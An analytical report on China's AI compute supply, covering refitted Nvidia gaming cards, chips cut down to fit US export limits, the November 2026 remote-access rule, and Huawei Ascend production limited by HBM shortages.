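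The clearest signs of factory-scale work involve the RTX 5090. TechRadar describes a video in which a Chinese manufacturer moves the processors and memory from these cards, thousands of them according to the headline, to two-slot boards for servers. Khan reports in *A Huge Inventory Of GeForce RTX 5090* that machines do part of the work. The refitted cards keep their original 32 gigabytes of memory. Tom's Hardware found one on sale for 29,000 yuan ($4,156), more than most ordinary RTX 5090s cost at the time, so buyers were paying extra just for a card that fits a server.

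Claims of an RTX 5090 with 96 gigabytes of memory deserve more doubt. In September 2026 a Shenzhen company offered one on Alibaba for $3,888, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba*. Dexter (2026), in *GeForce RTX 5090 с 96 ГБ памяти начали продавать в Китае*, thinks the card is technically possible, because Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 combines the same processor with 96 gigabytes. But the RTX Pro 6000 costs as much as $16,000 to $18,000, and the Alibaba price was 35 per cent below the US price of an unmodified RTX 5090. A seller probably could not buy an unmodified card, triple its memory and still make a profit at that price.

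Another 96-gigabyte card appeared in November inside a complete PC on Goofish. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *96 GB memóriás RTX 5090 tűnt fel Kínában* (2026), VIK-on identified its base as a version of the RTX Pro 6000, which ships with 96 gigabytes. If that is right, the card is little evidence that workshops can triple the memory of an ordinary RTX 5090.

### The sell-off of 2025

In April 2025 some Chinese data centres were selling off refitted cards. Liang and Chen's *China's AI data centers resort to reselling graphics cards*, in the Taiwanese trade publication DigiTimes, first reported the sales, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* gives the details. The centres needed customers for 70 to 75 per cent of their capacity to make a profit, but had them for less than 20 per cent. Renting out a card would have taken three to five years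 to recover its cost. So the owners pulled out 48-gigabyte RTX 4090Ds, refurbished them and sold them for 20,000 to 40,000 yuan each.

The sales may have other causes. TechRadar's *Data centers in China are dumping rare 48GB Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* suggests that some operators were making room for newer chips as interest moved from training to inference. Wccftech's *Chinese AI Firms Are Reportedly Dumping NVIDIA's RTX 4090D GPUs* describes them as an attempt to profit from rising card prices. All three explanations could be true at once, since an owner with idle cards has more reason to sell when prices are high.

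Sales of refitted cards are an unreliable measure of AI work. Data centres bought many of these cards but used less than a fifth of their capacity. TrendForce's *China’s AI Compute Dilemma* (2025) also describes idle Chinese data centres full of advanced Nvidia chips that companies and local governments had stockpiled. The low use of refitted cards therefore reflected overbuilding at least as much as any weakness of the cards.

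It is also weak evidence about demand under a cap. By June 2026, when smuggled accelerators had become scarce, Chinese buyers were turning to gaming cards again. Idle cards can return to use within days or weeks, so a country with many of them could respond to a cap before its factories could.

### Links, licences and firmware

Doubling the memory halves the number of cards a large model needs, but the cards still have to exchange data through slow PCIe slots because the RTX 4090 has no faster link.

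Nvidia's licence terms also restrict this use, at least on paper. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Forbids GeForce Driver Deployment in Data Centers* (2017) dates the ban on data-centre use to late 2017, when the company made an exception for cryptocurrency work. Under Nvidia's February 2025 driver licence, the software for its GeForce gaming cards may be used only on GeForce hardware that the user owns, and it "is not licensed for datacenter deployment". Users may not offer commercial hosting with the software, modify it or bypass its technical limits. The licence ends automatically if they break these terms.

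A large American cloud company would probably take those terms seriously, since it depends on Nvidia for its other chips. The terms have done little to stop Chinese operators, some of which openly rent out refitted cards. Nvidia might have more success with a technical barrier, such as a driver that does not work on cards with the wrong amount of memory. Refitters would then have to stay on old drivers or find a way around the check.

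Refitters depend on leaked firmware that, according to PC Gamer, lets them change the memory of chips from the RTX 4090's generation, so the RTX 5090 would need its own hack. The refitted cards' reliability is also unknown, because buyers can't tell who soldered a card or whether its memory chips came from a broken one.

### Donor cards and memory chips

Supplies of the RTX 4090 were already shrinking when VIK-on demonstrated the conversion. Refitters look for cards far beyond China. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) includes an interview with a buyer in the United States who strips graphics cards and ships the processors to Chinese companies, in violation of export law. A reader's comment on TechPowerUp (2025), which is only an anecdote, describes buyers in Singapore and Malaysia who pay about $2,500 in cash for any working RTX 4090. A refitter who paid that much and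 sold the converted card for $3,320 would still have made about $390.

Fraud is a risk in this market. The Tom's Hardware article *Scam Nvidia RTX 4090 uses a relabeled RTX 3080 Ti GPU* reports that a repair shop found an older processor and counterfeit memory in a supposed RTX 4090.

Memory has become another constraint. Each 48-gigabyte card uses as many memory chips as two ordinary RTX 4090s, so refitters need either new chips or a steady supply of broken cards. *NVIDIA & AMD Graphics Card Prices See Massive Increase in China* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that rising graphics memory costs had pushed up card prices by July 2026 and that shops were stockpiling. The chip priced at $24 in VIK-on's calculation may well cost more now.

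Donor cards would be harder to find under a global cap, because AI companies outside China would be bidding for them too.

### How many cards there are

Published evidence supports only a very wide range, from a few thousand refitted cards a year to perhaps 300,000, including those without extra memory. The lower figure rests on the videos and photographs of individual factories. For the upper one, the best starting point is the estimate by Gamers Nexus that the black market in AI graphics chips is worth billions of dollars a year. Most of that money probably goes on accelerators and complete servers. If $1 billion a year went on refitted cards at $3,500 each, the result would be:

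$1 billion ÷ $3,500 = about 286,000 cards

286,000 × 165 ÷ 990 = about 48,000 H100-equivalents

The $1 billion is an assumption, and the true figure could be a tenth of that. Even the high figure would equate to less than 0.5 per cent of the 10.1 million AI chips that makers shipped in 2025, many of which were faster than an H100.

At two hours a card, 100 technicians could refit about 120,000 cards in a year, so labour would not prevent the trade from growing. But refitters would have trouble finding that many RTX 4090s at a price that left them a profit.

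## China's purchases of chips built to stay under US limits

Refitted gaming cards make up only a small part of the AI hardware that China buys. Between late 2022 and April 2025, Chinese companies legally bought about 1.7 million data-centre chips that Nvidia had weakened to fit under American export limits. Together, these chips had the rated speed of about 380,000 H100s but the memory bandwidth of almost 2 million, so they added much more to China's capacity for inference than for training. In autumn 2026 Chinese companies ordered millions of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 workstation cards, though Nvidia expected to deliver only a small fraction of them in the following months.

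The United States changed its limits several times while the main seller and the main buyers stayed the same, so this resembles a natural experiment. It is imperfect because demand for AI computing grew enormously in those years, which would have raised purchases under any rule, and because, starting in 2025, the Chinese government discouraged or blocked some imports.

### Each limit and the chips that fitted under it

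| Limit | Chip | What Nvidia cut | Number bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A800 | Links, from 600 to 400 GB/s | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| October 2022 | H800 | Links, from 900 to 400 GB/s | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| October 2023 | H20 | Arithmetic, to 15% of the H200's | 1.5 million | 224,000 |
| October 2023 | RTX 4090D | Arithmetic, by about 11% | No published count | |
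| January 2026 | H200 | Nothing | Roughly 96,000 | Roughly 96,000 |

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the counts for the A800, H800 and H20. They are based on estimates by Epoch AI, which divides Nvidia's revenue from each chip by its typical price. Epoch AI also cites analysts who put H20 shipments in 2024 at about 1 million, which fits the total. The H200 figure is a rougher calculation from a single quarter's revenue.

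The first rule restricted a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia could therefore avoid the restriction by slowing either a chip's arithmetic or its links. It slowed the links of the A100 and H100 and kept their AI arithmetic at full speed.

In October 2023 the US government dropped the link-speed test and relied on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. Data-centre chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more now needed a licence unless their density was very low. The H20's TPP is about 2,370. The threshold for gaming cards was 4,800, and the RTX 4090 exceeded it with a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia disabled about a ninth of the card's processor units and sold the result as the RTX 4090D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

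Nvidia reacted faster than the US government. Epoch AI dates the A800's first shipments to the same month as the first rule, and the H20's to four months after the second. The government took a year to restrict the A800 and H800. Nvidia then sold the H20 for 14 months before the government stopped the sales.

### What slower links cost

The best evidence on the H800 is DeepSeek's V3, a sparse model with 671 billion weights, 37 billion of them active for each token. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the company trained it on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. The main run covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.66 million chip-hours. Training needs about six operations per active weight for each token:

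6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2.66 million × 3,600) = about 343 trillion operations per second per chip

That is 35 per cent of the H800's rated speed at 16 bits, close to the 40 per cent assumed for an H100 in the cost comparison. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the rated speed is twice as high, so the true utilisation was between 17 and 35 per cent.

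It is hard to say how much of the shortfall came from the links. DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processor units (15 per cent) to manage traffic between chips. An H100 would also have needed some units for this, so the slower links probably tied up less than 15 per cent of the chip's arithmetic capacity. Working around them also took engineering time, and they limited the model's design. A company with weaker engineers might have lost much more. But a cap that let makers sell H100s with slower links would remove little training capacity from the laboratories that matter most.

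### What the H20 kept

Nvidia reduced the H20's arithmetic throughput but kept its memory bandwidth high. The chip has 96 gigabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second, somewhat higher than an H100's. ChinaTalk calls it arguably more powerful than the H100 for inference.

Whether that is right depends on how many users share the chip and how long their texts are. With short texts, an H20 running the dense model from the section on inference (8 billion 8-bit weights) reaches its arithmetic limit at 18 simultaneous users. It produces more tokens than an H100 only up to about 22 users, and above 148 users the H100 produces almost seven times as many.

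With long texts, the H20 stays about a fifth faster at writing answers however many users it serves. At about 8,000 tokens per user, a typical model of this size needs a cache of roughly 1 gigabyte per user, and both chips take longer to read those caches than to do the arithmetic. The H20 is still almost seven times slower at reading prompts. It is therefore a good chip for writing long answers, including the attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning, but a poor one for most other training.

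Prices show the same split:

| | H20 at $12,000 | H100 at $25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per H100-equivalent of arithmetic | $80,000 | $25,000 |
| Price per terabyte per second of memory bandwidth | $3,000 | $7,500 |

H20s cost more than three times as much per unit of training capacity, but less than half as much per unit of memory bandwidth.

Together, the H20s added only 45 per cent more to China's arithmetic capacity than the A800s and H800s had added, but more than nine times as much memory bandwidth, about as much as 1.8 million H100s would provide. A limit on arithmetic therefore held back the growth of training capacity fairly well but did almost nothing to limit inference.

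The H20 cost more to manufacture than an H100 because it had more memory, yet it sold for half the price, according to the analyst Dylan Patel, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China hampered by U.S. sanctions*. Nvidia accepted the lower margin to keep its Chinese customers. Under a global cap, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used in chips like the H20 would still be scarce, so their supply could not grow as easily as the supply of gaming cards.

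### The stop in 2025 and the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell H20s to China. Sales stopped after reaching $4.6 billion that spring, according to Epoch AI. In the summer the government agreed to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, but it approved only limited quantities, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*. By then Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip. Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 were only about $50 million.

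Some of the demand probably moved to smuggled chips. ChinaTalk puts smuggling at about 140,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 312,000 in 2025, and cites the loss of the H20 as one reason for the increase. The 2025 estimate comes from a simulation that gave a range of 176,000 to 565,000. Smugglers had also begun carrying Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips, so smuggled capacity would have risen even if the number of chips had not.

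The January 2026 rule offered case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which includes the unmodified H200. Unlike with the earlier limits, Nvidia could not design a new chip to sit just below these, because the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted the review to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. Exporters also had to certify that production for China would not take factory capacity from American customers, and to have an independent American laboratory test the chips. The government routed the shipments through the United States to collect a 25 per cent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

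H200 deliveries to China were still negligible in mid-July, and both governments were scrutinising the trade, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first chips in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the American licences allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. For most of those chips, that meant Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

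Then the trade stopped again. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason. At $25,000 each, that sum would buy 96,000 chips, with more than two-fifths of the total arithmetic speed of all the H20s China bought in 14 months.

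### The RTX Pro 5500

Chinese companies were buying uncapped cards well before the H200 sales stopped. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that they had bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards to fill gaps in their computing power. They did so within a year, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*. If those cards averaged a fifth of an H100's rated speed, they added about 200,000 H100-equivalents, almost as many as the H20s did.

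The RTX Pro 5500, which Nvidia introduced that September, was better suited to data centres. *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7* (Lilly, 2026) lists 21,760 processor cores, 84 gigabytes of error-correcting graphics memory and a power draw of 600 watts. The card has 2.6 times the memory of the RTX 5090. Its bulk price in China was $11,400, the figure used in the cost comparison.

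The card's TPP is not public, but if Nvidia sells it under the consumer exemption, the export rules require a TPP below 4,800. That allows at most 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, compared with the 210 trillion assumed in the cost comparison. The comparison's higher figure of 420 trillion would give a TPP of 6,720, which exceeds the limit. At 210 to 300 trillion operations per second, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost $3.0 million to $4.2 million, and one card would equal 0.21 to 0.30 of an H100. The exemption depends on how Nvidia designs and markets a card, so it still applies when an internet company orders a million of them.

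By 20 October Chinese companies had ordered more than 6 million cards, about half of them for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. In early November Bloomberg reported orders worth $70 billion, or about 6.4 million cards at $11,000 each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*. A month later *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* (정, 2026), citing The Information, put the total above 10 million cards.

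Expected supply was far lower, though the reports differ widely. The last column counts each card as 0.21 of an H100.

| Report | What it covers | Cards | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, early November | Deliveries to China over the next few months, about 1% of orders | Tens of thousands | About 11,000 for 50,000 cards |
| Reuters, October | 5 to 10% of Chinese orders | 300,000 to 600,000, if orders are 6 million | 64,000 to 127,000 |
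| Reuters, October | Most that Nvidia could make worldwide in 2027 | 3 million | 640,000 |
| The Information, December | Planned production over one to two years | 6 million | 1.3 million |

The lowest figure covers only the first months, so it does not contradict the others. The 5 to 10 per cent is harder to reconcile with an output of 3 million cards, which would fill half of the orders for 6 million. Nvidia may have meant to sell most of the cards elsewhere, or the warning to partners may also have applied only to early deliveries. The difference matters because 3 million cards, if all went to China in 2027, would add more rated speed in one year than all the foreign AI accelerators China had legally bought, which ChinaTalk puts at about 460,000 H100-equivalents.

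*Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia told customers to expect samples in December and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027. The three large buyers planned to use the cards mainly for inference. The card is worse value for inference than the H20 was, because it costs about $8,000 per terabyte per second of memory bandwidth, compared with $3,000 for the H20. Chinese companies still wanted millions of them, which suggests they had few alternatives.

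### ByteDance's training tests

In *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training* (The Information, 2 December 2026), Liu cites three people with direct knowledge who said that ByteDance and other Chinese companies had also found a way to train AI models by connecting large numbers of Nvidia's desktop chips. According to 정's summary of the report, early tests indicated that linked RTX Pro 5500s could handle pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, for small models. Power use and running costs were higher than with data-centre chips.

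The result is plausible, because *Puro-2B* had already described training a model with 2 billion weights at high utilisation on a cluster of RTX 5090s. But nobody has published how many cards ByteDance linked, how large its models were, how long the tests ran or what utilisation they reached. The "small" models could have had 2 billion weights or 50 billion. The timing is also puzzling, because Nvidia had promised only samples of the RTX Pro 5500 by December. The companies may have bought cards from resellers or run some of the tests on similar cards.

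Utilisation matters more than the number of cards. Even the lowest delivery estimate would supply 10,000 RTX Pro 5500s. That many cards would need 73 days at 25 per cent utilisation, or six months at 10 per cent, to perform as much computation as DeepSeek-V3's main training run. High utilisation would also be much harder to reach with a model that large than in a test with a small one.

### The rule on foreign data centres

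Renting chips abroad had been China's largest source of AI computing. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had access to about 1 million H100-equivalents in foreign data centres (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), more than they had from domestic chips (about 900,000), smuggled chips (450,000) or legal imports (460,000). In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued guidance confirming that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company in any country, but Chinese companies could still rent chips owned by others.

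On 16 November 2026 the bureau filed a rule to close that route, and it took effect three days later. In its announcement, BIS (2026) gave the aim as preventing companies from getting around existing restrictions through remote computing in third countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the details in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026):

- Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will use the chips to provide Chinese-headquartered companies with a total TPP above 12 million.
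- The limit applies to linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing the chips among several sites.
- Data centres that already provide this much must obtain a licence within 90 days, which means by mid-February 2027.
- Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, unless the final customer is a qualifying American company.

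A TPP of 12 million equals about 760 H100s, or roughly 220 B300s. That is enough for a small research project but far too little to train a leading model.

The rule gave Chinese companies a strong reason to want more hardware in China. Replacing 1 million H100-equivalents of rented capacity would take 3.4 million to 4.8 million RTX Pro 5500s. Reported orders rose by a similar amount, from about 6.4 million in early November to more than 10 million in early December.

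That match is suggestive at best. Orders had passed 6 million almost a month before the rule, so the rule cannot explain most of them, though some buyers may have seen it coming and ordered early. The news that H200 shipments had stopped came one day after the bureau filed the rule, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Rented chips were also getting scarcer before the government acted. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that Nvidia's cloud partners had to reserve 51 per cent of their capacity for customers from outside China.

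### How much of the demand is real

The order totals may overstate demand, because buyers who expect a supplier to ration its product have a reason to order more than they want. A company that needs 100,000 cards and expects to receive a tenth of its order can ask for a million. Several partners may also have placed orders for the same customer. The totals come from anonymous sources and are weaker evidence of demand than the million cards that Chinese companies had reportedly already bought.

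Demand for these chips also depends on whether buyers hope to get better ones. In 2025 Nvidia offered China the RTX 6000D, another workstation card cut down to meet the rules. Stan reports that Chinese firms showed little interest because they hoped Washington would soon allow more powerful chips. As that hope faded and computing power stayed scarce, they ordered millions of units of a similar card. Buyers might also wait if they expected governments to abandon a global cap.

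The low delivery estimates do not reliably indicate supply under a cap. Two of Reuters' sources expected Nvidia to use much of its capacity at TSMC for Rubin, its next generation of data-centre chips. A cap that limited Rubin would free some of that capacity for workstation cards.

China's record may also overstate substitution because Nvidia was free to design the A800, H800 and H20 around the published limits. A global cap that accepted only existing products, as the January 2026 rule did, would have kept all three off the market. The RTX Pro 5500 would be harder to exclude because it uses the same silicon as a gaming card Nvidia already makes.

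## Huawei's Ascend chips and SMIC's 7-nanometre production

Besides buying weakened American chips, China makes its own accelerators on an older process node. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, with a combined rated speed equal to about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output for the year is about 23 million H100-equivalents. The older node makes each Ascend chip slow, but a shortage of HBM now limits Huawei's output more than the node does. A global cap might end that shortage by freeing the HBM that now goes into leading accelerators.

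### Printing fine lines with DUV light

A lithography machine uses light to project a chip's pattern onto a wafer. DUV machines can print lines about 80 nanometres apart in one exposure, but the tightest wires in SMIC's newest process, called N+3, are 32.5 nanometres apart. EUV machines print finer lines in one exposure, but China cannot buy them.

SMIC closes the gap with multiple patterning. One version exposes the same layer two or more times, with each new set of lines falling between the earlier ones. Another gets several lines out of a single exposure. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, cut open a Huawei phone processor and inferred that SMIC had used the second version for the fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors:

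1. Print parallel lines 128 nanometres apart.
2. Coat both sides of each line with a thin film, then remove the line itself. Two thin walls remain in its place, 64 nanometres apart.
3. Treat those walls as the new lines and repeat step 2. The spacing falls to 32 nanometres.

Further exposures cut away the pieces the design does not need. The tightest wires also appear to need two rounds of doubling, and the next two wire layers need one. The process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, an older process that uses some EUV.

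If a layer needs three passes through the lithography machine instead of one, the machine finishes a third as many wafers. Each new pattern also has to line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometres. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that N+3 matches N6 on density but not on cost or maturity.

SemiWiki is more favourable to the older DUV machines, reporting that two DUV exposures cost much less than one EUV exposure and use half the energy, and that even four use just under 85 per cent as much energy. If that is right, printing a layer with DUV is not expensive in itself. But the extra steps create more chances for defects, which are especially costly for large chips.

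### Yield and the size of a die

Yield is the share of dies that work. If defects fall at random, the chance that a die has none is:

yield = e^(−defects per square centimetre × die area)

In an example from Epoch AI, a phone chip of 137 square millimetres has a yield of 70 per cent, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies the same defect rate to larger dies on a standard 300-millimetre wafer.

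| Die | Area | Yield | Dies per wafer | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 137 mm² | 70% | 459 | 321 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 35% | 143 | 50 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 18% | 80 | 14 |
| Near the maximum size | 800 mm² | 12% | 65 | 8 |

The Ascend 950 and its predecessor, the 910C, each use two dies, but the 950's are smaller. A wafer yields enough dies for 25 Ascend 950s or 7 Ascend 910Cs. At 16-bit precision, the 910C has about 0.79 of an H100's rated speed and the 950 has 0.5, but a wafer of 950s still provides more than twice as much total computing power. This probably explains why Huawei chose smaller dies when it came to depend more on SMIC, after TSMC had made many of the dies for the 910C.

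The 70 per cent figure is only an illustration, and SMIC's real yields are not public. A chipmaker can also sell a die with a defect if it switches off the damaged part, which would make the large dies less wasteful than they look here.

Even with these poor yields, Huawei needs only a small share of SMIC's output. It will make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, which will take about 53,000 wafers if a fifth of the finished packages fail. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) conservatively puts SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. At the 2026 rate, one month's production could supply the logic dies for all of the year's Ascend 950s.

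### Counting chips by their memory

Because memory is scarcer than logic, Epoch AI bases most of its estimate on the memory Huawei can get. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent went to Huawei. The 910B, an older Ascend chip, uses four stacks and the 910C uses eight, and a fifth of packages fail.

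stacks that reached Huawei: 13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million

used in late 2024 and 2025: (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million

left for 2026: 2.8 million ÷ 8 × 0.8 = 280,000 Ascend 910Cs

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) smuggled in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips, bringing the total to 430,000. The table shows the estimate for all of 2026. The 950DT is the Ascend 950 with HBM, and the 950PR is the version with slower memory.

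| Chip | Source of its memory | Chips | Rated speed in H100s | Memory bandwidth in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 | 358,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 | 411,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 | 287,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 96,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 1.15 million |

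Only 16 per cent of the chips use Chinese-made HBM. Half use no HBM, if Epoch AI is right that the 950PR has none. Huawei calls the 950PR's memory a low-cost kind of HBM, but it has only half the bandwidth of the 910C's memory, and a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

Each row is uncertain for a different reason. The 750,000 figure comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. Epoch AI estimated smuggled memory by converting the unusually high revenue of two Samsung memory distributors into gigabytes at an assumed $15 each, and it calls the result highly speculative. The estimate for Chinese HBM depends on how quickly new production lines start up and how long a wafer takes to become a finished chip. Epoch AI's assumptions about these two timings cut that estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Without them, Huawei's total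 would be about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, still only about 5 per cent of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI's total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because half of the total also comes from reported plans.

### Signs of the memory shortage

Prices in 2026 support the view that HBM is the main limit. Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) put the price of a 950DT in September at more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255), up 20 to 50 per cent in two months. At that price, the 10²⁴ FLOP run in the cost comparison would cost about $3.7 million on the 950DT instead of $2.5 million. Chinese chipmakers were buying HBM on the grey market at several times the price foreign buyers paid.

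The price of the 950PR also rose by about a third during the year, from roughly 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000. If that chip really has no HBM, the HBM shortage cannot have raised its cost directly. Buyers may have turned to it because the other Ascend chips were scarce, or ordinary memory may have become more expensive.

*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information that by November Huawei was asking some customers to find their own high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT. Huawei had told customers that the chip would mostly use HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, which American rules bar from selling HBM to China. Under those rules, whether a package is restricted depends on its processor, and one smuggling route exploits this. Packaging firms attach HBM to processors too weak for any data centre, couriers carry the packages over the border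 from Hong Kong, and workshops heat them until the memory comes off, which cracks or warps many of the stacks.

A broker in Shenzhen said the price of a unit of HBM3E, a recent kind of HBM, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. A 950DT has four stacks, so if a unit is one stack, smuggled memory alone would cost about $16,000 per chip. The account relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, so it is better evidence that HBM is scarce than of how much is smuggled.

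### Higher estimates and Huawei's targets

Some published figures for Ascend production are much higher, but they often describe what SMIC could make if memory were plentiful. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if it had HBM for every logic die, but expected 250,000 to 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. They put Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's figure of 800,000. SMIC was on course to make enough dies that year for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, which left many dies without memory.

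Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million for 2026 exceeds the lower forecast because Huawei found ways around the HBM shortage. Epoch AI thinks some of the foreign HBM lasted into 2026, whereas Patel and colleagues expected it to run out by the end of 2025. Huawei also used slower memory in the 950PR, a chip meant mainly for prefill, although Patel and colleagues had considered such memory unsuitable for large-scale inference.

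Huawei's public targets mostly concern the speed of whole systems. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech at the company's annual conference, Xu (2025) said that Huawei's Atlas 950 system would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's next rack. The Atlas 950 has 8,192 chips and the Nvidia rack has 72, so the claim implies that each Nvidia chip is about 17 times as fast as each Huawei chip. The total capacity Huawei adds depends on the speed per chip multiplied by the number of chips, not on the speed of a single system.

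### Many weak chips on fast links

Weak chips are more useful when combined in large systems. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks and is rated at up to 300,000 trillion operations per second. A rack of 72 B300s is rated at about 162,000 trillion at 16 bits, so Huawei's system is 1.9 times as fast with 5.3 times as many chips.

Each chip in the CloudMatrix can send 400 gigabytes per second to the others at the same time. Nvidia's chips can send 900 within a rack but only 100 between racks. A job in which 300 chips constantly exchange data may therefore suit Huawei's system better than one would expect from its chips' speed. Running a sparse model is one example, because its experts can be spread across hundreds of chips, which leaves each chip less to store and compute.

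This approach uses more electricity for the same amount of computing. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (2025) estimated that the system draws about four times as much power as Nvidia's 72-chip rack of the time but does less than twice as much arithmetic. The Atlas 950 should have a similar disadvantage. If each of its chips draws 700 watts, as the cost comparison assumed, and cooling and other equipment add half as much again, the full system needs about 8.6 megawatts. About 1,800 B300s would have the same rated speed at 16 bits and need 3.8 megawatts. Huawei's optical links probably widen the gap, since a system with more chips also needs more switches and optical parts, which use power and break down.

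At 8,192 chips, Huawei can no longer give every chip a full-speed path to every other chip. It connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the system, which it calls a SuperPoD. Data moving between groups use shared links that can become congested. Huawei's own figures imply some loss of performance, since the Atlas 950 has about 27 times the CloudMatrix's rated speed but Xu promised only 17 times the training speed. The rated speeds compare the Atlas 950's 8-bit arithmetic with the older system's 16-bit arithmetic.

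Customers are buying these systems. Huawei had deployed more than 300 of its 384-chip systems by September 2025 and more than 1,000 a year later, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). TechNode also reported in *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) that the company planned to rent out Ascend 950 clusters in China from 30 September 2026 and worldwide from 30 November.

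### Training on Ascend

Huawei has trained large models on its own chips. Its technical report *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a dense model with 135 billion weights, trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips at about 50 per cent utilisation. By the usual rule of six operations per weight and token, that took:

6 × 135 billion × 13.2 trillion = 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about three times the computation in DeepSeek-V3's main training run. A second report, *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), gives 30 per cent utilisation for a sparse model with 718 billion weights on about 6,000 chips. Sparse models are harder to train efficiently because their experts exchange so much data, and most leading Chinese laboratories build sparse models. The 30 per cent figure is therefore more relevant, and it matches the utilisation assumed for the 950DT in the cost comparison.

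Both results come from Huawei, which makes the chips and writes their software. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Ascend chips suggests that outsiders find them harder to use. Patel and colleagues also report that Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still ran most of its inference on Western hardware in 2025.

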